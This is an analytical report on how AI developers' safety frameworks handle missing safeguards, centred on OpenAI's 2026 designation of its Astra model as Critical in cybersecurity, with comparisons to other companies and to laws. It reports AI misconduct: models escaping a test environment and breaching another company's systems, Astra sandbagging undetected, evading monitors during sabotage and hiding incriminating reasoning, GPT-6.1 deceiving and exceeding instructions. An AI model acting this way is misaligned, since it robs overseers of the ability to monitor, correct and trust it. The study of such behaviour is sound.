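The framework included a hypothetical cybersecurity example. In it, staff discover a better way to prompt a model and predict that a model still in training will reach the critical level within six months. OpenAI stops training that model until the safeguards are ready, and an outside auditor confirms that they work, if OpenAI can find a qualified auditor.

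### The 2025 rule

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the four grades to two thresholds. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". Models with High capability need adequate safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability also need them during development.

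In cybersecurity, a model equipped with suitable tools is Critical if it can do either of two things:

- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help;
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

The 2023 version of the first condition covered "all software projects", a standard hardly any model could ever meet. The 2025 wording made the rule stricter because a less capable model would trigger it.

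The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Under this clause, OpenAI could resume development once it had specified the standard, even if it had not yet met it. But the framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is in development, so specifying the standard would not be enough to comply with the whole policy.

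OpenAI did not include a Critical standard in its framework. Its example safeguards and list of security controls were for High models, and it warned that many of the techniques in the examples needed further research. It said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

The 2023 rule set a crude standard by requiring safeguards to lower a model's test score from critical to high. OpenAI dropped this method in 2025 as "flawed". There is a good case against it, because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will get low scores on such tests even if a determined user can get around the refusals. But outsiders at least knew what the safeguards were supposed to achieve, and the new version did not specify this for Critical models.

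### The clause on rivals

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its required safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another company has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's, and share information to show that they are. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism when it appeared.

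The clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 version, which could apply when a rival was only about to cross a threshold. But OpenAI's advisers also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when they assess whether safeguards are sufficient for a release, and none of the clause's conditions apply to that judgment. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra.

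### The slowdown in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused research in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access, then checked each piece of work before letting it resume.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. The company introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, better protection for the model weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these requirements.

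Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily. The company still intended to release the model eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

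OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Most of the affected work was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The table combines that statement with the 1 September update.

| Work | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Paused for two weeks |
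| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold on 18 August, restarted on 28 August |
| Astra and cybersecurity research that missed the new requirements | Much of it still paused on 18 August, until it complied |
| Smaller training runs and tests | Continued under stricter controls, though some experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September |

In the new monitoring system, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

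OpenAI estimated that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it watches, though this varies widely by task. The company had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted the company had left an earlier model unmonitored because it underestimated what the model could do. Any policy based on thresholds has this weakness, because its rules for dangerous models don't apply to a model the company wrongly considers harmless.

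OpenAI also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the rewrite as necessary because models were reaching thresholds that the company had only imagined when it drafted most of the document in 2023.

### The designation and the release

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on a public benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known flaws. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the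 defences of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

In the same announcement, OpenAI set out what safeguards for such a model had to do. They had to stop malicious people from using Astra for serious attacks, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took on its own. OpenAI reported these results:

- Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account checks provide further protection if the model itself fails to refuse.
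- OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks along with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release under its framework. It put the model on general release two days later, with restrictions on cybersecurity work. According to Fortune (2026), Astra's most advanced abilities were initially available only to a small group that included the US government and companies in a trusted-access programme, which OpenAI declined to name. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

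OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these were mostly tests in which it had instructed the model to misbehave. Still, Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and the release depended on monitoring as one of its main safeguards.

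### GPT-6.1 and the unfinished framework

In late September OpenAI cancelled the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done poorly on alignment tests. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it was more deceptive than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its instructions. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model for later versions while it worked on the faults.

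On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards during research, internal use and public release. It now trains models without internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Later that month OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable AI models may become. But by early December, three months after releasing the first Critical model, it had not published a third version of the Preparedness Framework.

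### Whether the pause followed the rule

Read literally, the 2025 rule required OpenAI to stop developing Astra until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped only some of the work. By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluations were running under the new controls, and the company never announced a complete halt.

OpenAI has two possible defences. One is that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out Critical capability, and the rule did not apply until it designated the model Critical. This is weak because the framework requires extra safeguards even for models that OpenAI merely forecasts will become Critical. The company also treated 7 August as the trigger for its new controls.

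The better defence is that the halt had to last only until OpenAI specified a standard, and its 7 August list of controls could count as one. OpenAI then let work resume wherever the work met those controls. This reading fits the wording, but it means a halt could begin and end on the same day. OpenAI also needed nobody's approval for its standard, whereas Swedish utilities needed the government to approve their nuclear waste plan before they could fuel a reactor.

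OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the framework requires safeguards for internal use and that the company paused work until it complied. This description matches the general rule for Critical models but omits the stricter instruction to halt.

It is also unclear how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. On 1 September OpenAI said the two-week pause followed the July incident, and its staff had told a security conference that they were slowing research before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model's release was a few weeks late because "everything was paused" after the incident and the company then took extra time over safety. However, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction" to the incident, and links the pause to the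 framework.

The threshold probably extended and widened a slowdown that had already begun. It also led OpenAI to start monitoring all of Astra's tool use on 7 August, because of the possible Critical capability. The delay was expensive, and Forlini notes that it was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign. She argued that companies should take "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than wait for a fixed period, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

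### A standard written after the threshold

OpenAI wrote the Critical standard after it had a model that needed to meet it. It introduced the first new controls the morning after it concluded that Astra might be Critical, and it was still "defining" the stronger requirements in the following weeks. On 1 September, it gave its fullest public description of the necessary safeguards and, in the same announcement, reported its finding that Astra had them.

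There are good reasons to write a standard late, as Anthropic argued when it explained why it had left its higher levels undefined. By August 2026, OpenAI had tested Astra and learned from an incident that its research systems were less secure than it had thought. Standards based on that knowledge are probably better than any it could have written sixteen months earlier.

But OpenAI had time to write at least a provisional standard. It had treated a model as High in cybersecurity since February 2026, so it knew that Critical was the next step. Its 2023 example assumed six months' warning, but with Astra it had a few days of test results. Since OpenAI was relying on a forecast, it needed a standard ready in case the forecast came late.

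By August, a strict standard had also become much harder to accept. Nobody knows how long a demanding requirement will delay a model that doesn't exist yet, but once the model is nearly finished, everyone involved can see which requirements it could meet within weeks and which would take a year. OpenAI's staff may have ignored the likely delays entirely, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company based its standard on the safeguards a Critical model needed or on those it could have ready by September.

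Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI is supposed to choose a measure for each safeguard and a level of effectiveness it must reach. Its 1 September announcement gave Astra's results but not the required levels. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a deliberately difficult test, so about one in twelve got past its own refusals. That might be acceptable with several other layers of protection, but without the required levels, readers cannot tell whether OpenAI would have delayed the release at 85 percent.

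When Congress relaxed its exhaust limits, anyone could compare the new limits with the old ones. OpenAI defined the dangerous capability in advance but did not specify what safeguards had to achieve. Nobody could accuse it of relaxing its standard for Critical safeguards, because there was no earlier standard to compare against.

For Astra, OpenAI mostly relied on safeguards it already used. It applied classifiers, isolated environments and monitoring of written reasoning more widely and strictly, which is why it could move from a possible Critical finding to a release in 27 days. Because of the threshold, the company had to spend money and effort on known methods, but the episode doesn't show what it would do if a model needed a safeguard that nobody knew how to build.

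### Who decided that the safeguards were enough

OpenAI made the decision itself. Under the 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, with or without the group's participation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside experts may test a model or its safeguards if OpenAI thinks it is warranted, but they cannot block a release.

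The 2023 version promised independent audits of the tests, but OpenAI controlled how often they took place. It is also unclear who does the internal work now. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the company says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Several senior safety staff, including the head of safety systems, had also left by August.

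Outside testers' findings on Astra were less reassuring than OpenAI's. Apollo Research, which had early access, found that Astra often recognised when it was being tested. It concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, Transformer reported. OpenAI partly acknowledged the problem on 9 September, when it added to the system card that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

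Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had called Astra "our most aligned model to date". OpenAI and the institute tested the model in different situations, so both results could be correct. The institute noted that Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which might have made it less careful. But Astra also attacked targets that it had described as real.

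Jackson gives OpenAI credit for holding back GPT-6.1, but objects to a private company making such decisions. OpenAI loses money whenever it delays, and some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. The cancellation shows that OpenAI can hold back a product even at a bad time, just before its annual developer event. However, OpenAI did not publish the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet, so outsiders could not check the cancellation any better than the earlier approval.

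California law provides a limited outside check by requiring the largest developers, since the start of 2026, to publish a safety framework and follow it. To comply, OpenAI wrote a separate document promising to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of human control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing Astra and two earlier models without publishing any tiers. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

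A violation can cost up to $1 million, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that the law also lets each company choose its own rules. So even strict enforcement would not have required OpenAI to write its Critical standard before it built Astra, or to let anyone else decide whether the model met it.

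## Joint commitments and other companies' frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their frameworks alone, but both also signed a joint promise to stop if their safeguards fall short. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists nine American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada and Zhipu from China.

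Each company agreed to use thresholds for severe risk and to explain how it would keep its models below them. According to *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, the companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the thresholds.

The promise covers development as well as release, so it is as broad as Anthropic's original one. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the clause applies only "in the extreme". Companies also only have to explain how they will identify safeguards, which they can do before they have any.

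### Who has kept the Seoul promise

Four more companies signed later: Magic, NVIDIA, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, by METR's count. Its index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six that had not: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu). Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, had never signed.

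METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve published frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no condition for halting development, although all four had promised one in Seoul.

Even the count of eight is generous, because it includes NVIDIA, which mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" without explaining when that would be. Magic, a small developer of coding models, has an unusual condition for pausing. If its models pass certain benchmark scores before it has adequate tests for dangerous abilities, it will stop developing the models until the tests are ready.

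*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored each of the companies' frameworks below 25 percent for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable definitions. This makes the Seoul promise hard to break, because a company can always judge that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### What the frameworks require at their highest thresholds

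The table below draws on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and xAI's June framework (2026). The entries for Amazon and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, come from METR's December 2025 comparison.

| Company | Highest threshold | Safeguard stated for it | If no adequate safeguard exists |
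|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Security in line with RAND's SL4, if the whole field adopts it, and a written safety case | No explicit pause. Development can continue if Google judges security adequate, for instance because it matches that of similar models |
| Meta | "Critical": further development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or release could uniquely enable one | Tighter access to the weights, and tested safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate" | Development proceeds only if the risk is within "acceptable levels" |
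| Microsoft | "Critical": for example, a model can automate all AI research at a fraction of the labour cost | The strongest security, and safeguards that reduce the risk to medium or low | Development and release pause until safeguards catch up |
| xAI | Unspecified "risk tiers" in four areas | Training to refuse, standing instructions and filters | xAI will "only proceed" if it finds the risk acceptable |
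| Amazon | "Critical" abilities in weapons, cyberattacks or AI research | Measures that stop users from drawing out the ability | No release until Amazon has adequate safeguards, but no promise about development |
| G42 | A frontier model with critical functions | Protection against jailbreaks even by attackers with state support | Restricted release, and a pause in development if security falls short |

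Microsoft makes the clearest promise to stop if a necessary safeguard doesn't exist yet. It acknowledges that security for Critical models needs "further work and investment", and it promises to pause if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. Its executives decide whether that has happened. G42 also states its condition clearly, and its top standard for release may exceed anything Anthropic or OpenAI has achieved, since outsiders without state support have repeatedly found jailbreaks in leading models.

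Google's security recommendations have a qualification like the one Anthropic adopted in 2026. Google DeepMind thinks they will have "limited social utility" unless every frontier developer follows them. When judging whether a release is acceptable, the company can also consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards.

In an earlier version of its framework, Meta wrote that if a model reached the Critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development". The 2026 version changed the heading for Critical models from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations", but the commitment changed less than the heading suggests. Meta still promises to continue developing such a model only once it has tested safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate. The threshold also became easier to meet. A model used to count as Critical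 only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, but it can now qualify if continued development would "substantially contribute" to one.

But the new version is looser in other ways. Its summary table requires only "acceptable levels" of risk during development, and a Critical model's weights must be protected only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI* presents the update as more rigorous, which is fair for the threshold but much less so for the measures required once a model crosses it.

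Meta publishes a number that a safeguard has to reach, which OpenAI did not do for Astra. In Meta's example of its standard for release, a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on a test about biological weapons, and at least 40 percent of the time when testers use typical jailbreaks. Up to 60 percent of its answers to jailbreak attempts could therefore be unsafe. That is a weak standard, although Meta may raise it for more capable models. Because the number is public, outsiders can at least see that it is weak, and will be able to see if Meta lowers it.

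xAI has moved the other way. In 2025 it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The sections on these risks in its June 2026 framework refer to a set of benchmarks without giving pass marks.

### Google DeepMind's levels for undermining human control

Safeguards are least developed for loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. Google DeepMind was unusually open about this in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It described two levels of "instrumental reasoning", meaning a model's ability to work out steps that would serve its goals.

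At level 1, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without added safeguards, Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The suggested safeguard was an automated monitor that checks the model's written reasoning for signs of plans to undermine human control.

A model reaches level 2 when Google DeepMind can no longer rule out the danger even with the level 1 monitoring in place. For level 2 safeguards, Google DeepMind wrote "Future work" and added that it was researching approaches. It did not promise to stop if a model reached level 2 before those safeguards existed, and it called the whole scheme "illustrative only".

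In the version in force since April 2026, Google DeepMind replaced both levels with a single threshold for stealth and situational awareness, worded almost exactly like the old level 1. The new threshold has more practical effect than level 1 did, because a model that reaches it must undergo periodic risk assessments, which also cover risky uses inside Google. If Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

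Google can pass an assessment either by showing that its safeguards reduce the risk enough or by judging that the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. That judgement is difficult to make about a model that can tell when someone is testing it. The requirement applies only to release and high-risk internal use, "not further development", so Google can go on training a model that has crossed the threshold.

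A GovAI researcher's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement overall, mainly because it deals with some risks before they become severe. But the reviewer finds the stealth threshold vague and notes that Google doesn't say which tests would decide whether a model had reached it, or who can block a release.

Google dropped level 2, the only place where it acknowledged that its main safeguard might stop working, when such a failure was becoming more likely. A few months later, OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes get past its monitors when testers told it to sabotage their work. Google may have thought a threshold without a safeguard was useless, and as written it nearly was. Instead of dropping the level, Google could have added a default outcome, such as pausing further training until it had a second safeguard that did not rely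 on reading the model's reasoning.

Other companies are no further along on loss of control. Microsoft added it to its list of risks in February 2026 but is still researching how to test for it and how much risk to accept, so it has no loss-of-control threshold that would trigger its promised pause. xAI describes loss-of-control scenarios as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify" and relies on measuring related tendencies such as deception.

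Meta has the most concrete approach. Instead of trying to list the disasters that might follow, it asks whether people have lost a particular means of control. It names two:

- They can no longer evaluate a model's safety before release, either because new abilities appear faster than the company can test them or because the model behaves differently in tests than in use.
- They can no longer monitor a model in operation, because it disables its monitors or learns to behave well only in front of them.

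Meta also treats a model as Critical if its release would create a new catastrophic risk that nobody can adequately measure. This is a sensible way to handle a missing technique, since being unable to measure a risk becomes a reason to hold back. But Meta's safeguards for loss of control are as unclear as other companies'. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* called the industry's safeguards in this area "vastly underdeveloped" and found that companies mostly described open research questions.

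### What European and Californian law adds

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the measures that METR quotes, a company must define measurable risk tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must act before going further.

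Under the first rule, a company always has to describe a danger beyond its current model, but not the safeguard for that danger. The rule therefore permits gaps like OpenAI's Critical threshold without a Critical standard. The second rule reads like a pause condition, and xAI copied it almost word for word, but each company decides for itself what is acceptable.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore force a company to stop offering a model in Europe. Stopping a training run in the United States would be much harder, and the company could keep using the model internally there and selling it to customers outside Europe.

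California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. In it, they must explain how they set thresholds, apply safeguards and review whether these are adequate before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law gives the state no power to halt a model it considers dangerous. The state can fine a company for breaking its own promise to pause, but not for failing to pause if the company never promised to.

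Companies now have a reason to promise less, because since January 2026 breaking a pledge to "stop development" can be an offence. In 2025 such a pledge was a statement of intent. Meta softened its wording after the law passed but did not cite the law as the reason, and Microsoft kept its promise to pause in a revision made partly to comply with the same law. The fine is unlikely to worry either company much, though a public finding that it broke its safety policy might.

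The laws have had some effect on which risks companies cover. In its record of changes, Microsoft attributes its 2026 update to the European code and to new laws in California and New York, and the first change listed is the addition of manipulation and loss of control.

### Amodei's principles for legislation

In the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, independent evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most capable models. Lifland (2026) quotes the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response for the forecasting group AI Futures Project.

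Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would also examine the models. After following a set procedure, the government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This goes well beyond the Californian law and covers the stage where the European law is weakest.

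The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company builds a significantly more capable model. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve later ones. A regulator could make the period much longer.

Lifland modelled a waiting period that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement. In the model, it delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of wide ranges, and they depend heavily on the model's assumptions about how fast AI can improve itself.

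Lifland supports the power to block models, but thinks limiting the computing power companies may use for AI research would work better than blocking models that lack adequate safeguards. Nobody can yet measure a model's risk precisely, so officials would face a disputed judgement about each one. They could check compliance with a limit on computing power by counting chips and hours of use.

Amodei's waiting period has a similar advantage, since once a regulator has decided which models count, it only has to check that 90 days have passed. Neither rule requires anyone to define a safeguard that doesn't exist, but a company could wait out the 90 days without making its model any safer. The proposal's power to block a model does put pressure on companies to find safeguards, but it leaves those safeguards undefined because it depends on what officials consider "unacceptable".

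Amodei would also leave companies open to lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval his argument that following the new law should not protect a company that failed to take reasonable care, and that states should be free to set stricter rules. After an accident, a court could then find that a company should have used a safeguard no regulator had specified. This gives companies some reason to develop such safeguards, but a lawsuit comes too late if the accident is a catastrophe.

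### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On the day Amodei published the essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their models may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

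Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next one. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>, then:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup>

Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

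Perplexity is attractive as a basis for a limit because it is a single number that anyone with access to the model and an agreed text can calculate. Pretraining improves the text prediction that perplexity measures, so a company could watch the number during training and stop at the limit. Tests of dangerous abilities are slower and, as Anthropic found with biology, often ambiguous.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own perplexity figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

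The last objection is probably the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable by moving its computing power to this kind of training. It could also game the limit, for instance by training a model to do badly on the agreed text while leaving its other abilities alone. The 1970 exhaust limits had less of this problem because they applied to the pollutants themselves, whereas perplexity is only a rough indicator of danger.

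The proposal calls for adequate safeguards at each limit, as OpenAI's framework did for Critical models. Even with a better measure, the companies would still have to agree on what "adequate" means.

### Bills in Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of tests, and leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by early December 2026.

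- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it leaves the required safeguards undefined.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The burden would then fall on the company to satisfy the regulator, rather than on the regulator to act in time.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for harm that their models do to others without being told to. It would also let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow.

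The SAFE AI Act is closest to Amodei's outline, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The leading companies will probably train several more generations of models by then.

A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and systems that show certain warning signs, and would pause advanced development, Reason reported in November 2026. The bill does not address safeguards. Its critics mainly object that the ban would cover models already in use, a complaint reflected in the article's headline.

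An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei wants to negotiate with China on safety while keeping the controls on chip exports, whereas the ozone treaty dropped its trade restrictions for any country that joined. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate. Unlike most of the other proposals, his states a default outcome. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without falling behind.

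## Why some deadlines worked and others were waived

Default outcomes like the one in Lifland's plan are often not carried out. In six of the eight cases below, the text called for a product or activity to stop if the safeguard was missing. Only two of the stoppages lasted. Countries ended nearly all production of CFCs, and California still allows no new reactors.

| Case | How far off the technique was | Who had to develop it | Who could relax the rule | Default outcome | Rivals bound too? | Result |
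|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car exhaust, 1970 | Devices existed for two pollutants but wore out; the third was harder | Carmakers and their suppliers | EPA for a year, then Congress | No sales of new cars | Yes | Limits met 5 to 18 years late |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals, 1987 | Close for some uses, unknown for others | Chemical producers and users | Treaty members | Production cut, later banned | Yes, with trade limits on outsiders | Deadlines moved forward, with exemptions |
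| Cellulosic biofuel, 2007 | Worked only in the laboratory | Fuel producers, but the duty fell on refiners | EPA, which had to waive | Refiners buy credits | Yes | 4% of the 2022 target, mostly biogas |
| Nuclear waste, 1976–77 | Plausible but undemonstrated | California: federal government. Sweden: reactor owners | California: legislature. Sweden: government and parliament | No new reactors | California: only in some states. Sweden: yes | California: still waiting. Sweden: plan accepted |
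| Handguns, 2002 and 2007 | Demonstrated, but not in a complying product | Gun makers | State legislatures | Old models stay on sale | Yes, within the state | New Jersey repealed its mandate; a court blocked California's |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Filters close, top-level security far off | Anthropic, hoping for government help | Anthropic | Pause in training or release | No | Filters built, pause promise mostly dropped |
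| OpenAI, 2025 | Mostly known methods, but no written standard | OpenAI | OpenAI | Halt in development | No | Partial slowdown, then release |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Unspecified | Each company | Each company | No development or release | Signatories only, each with its own thresholds | 12 of 20 had published frameworks by December 2025 |

Both lasting stoppages could be enforced with fairly little disruption. Most CFC users had an alternative by the time production ended, and the rest could apply for exemptions. In California, for most of the period, hardly anyone wanted to build a reactor. Where enforcement would have been very disruptive, as when the EPA would have had to close Detroit's factories, the people in charge avoided it.

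The outcome depended partly on how developed the missing technique was when the deadline was set. Catalysts, some of the new refrigerants and text filters all existed in some form by then, and companies worked on them until they were good enough. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), from the American technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes an argument that regulated firms stick to well-established methods, even costly ones, to avoid uncertainty. If that is right, deadlines will be better at spreading existing techniques than at producing new ones.

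Sweden and California lacked the same technique at the same time, but the results were very different. Swedish reactor owners could do the required work themselves, while Californian utilities couldn't. Gun makers had the relevant skills but little to lose by waiting.

### When research pays

A simple economic model, with invented numbers, shows how the chance of a waiver affects whether a firm invests in research. The firm can spend c on research that has probability p of producing the technique it needs to comply. If the research succeeds, complying costs a further k. If the research fails, or the firm never tries, the firm owes a penalty F, which the regulator waives with probability w.

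A firm that does no research can expect to lose (1 − w)F. A firm that does the research can expect to lose c + pk + (1 − p)(1 − w)F. The second amount is smaller, so research pays, if:

p[(1 − w)F − k] > c

Suppose that research costs $30 million and has a 50 percent chance of success, and that complying would cost $60 million.

- With a penalty of $1,000 million and a 90 percent chance of a waiver, the left side is 0.5 × (0.1 × 1,000 − 60) = 20. That is less than 30, so the firm does not invest.
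- With a penalty of $200 million and a 20 percent chance of a waiver, it is 0.5 × (0.8 × 200 − 60) = 50, so the firm invests.

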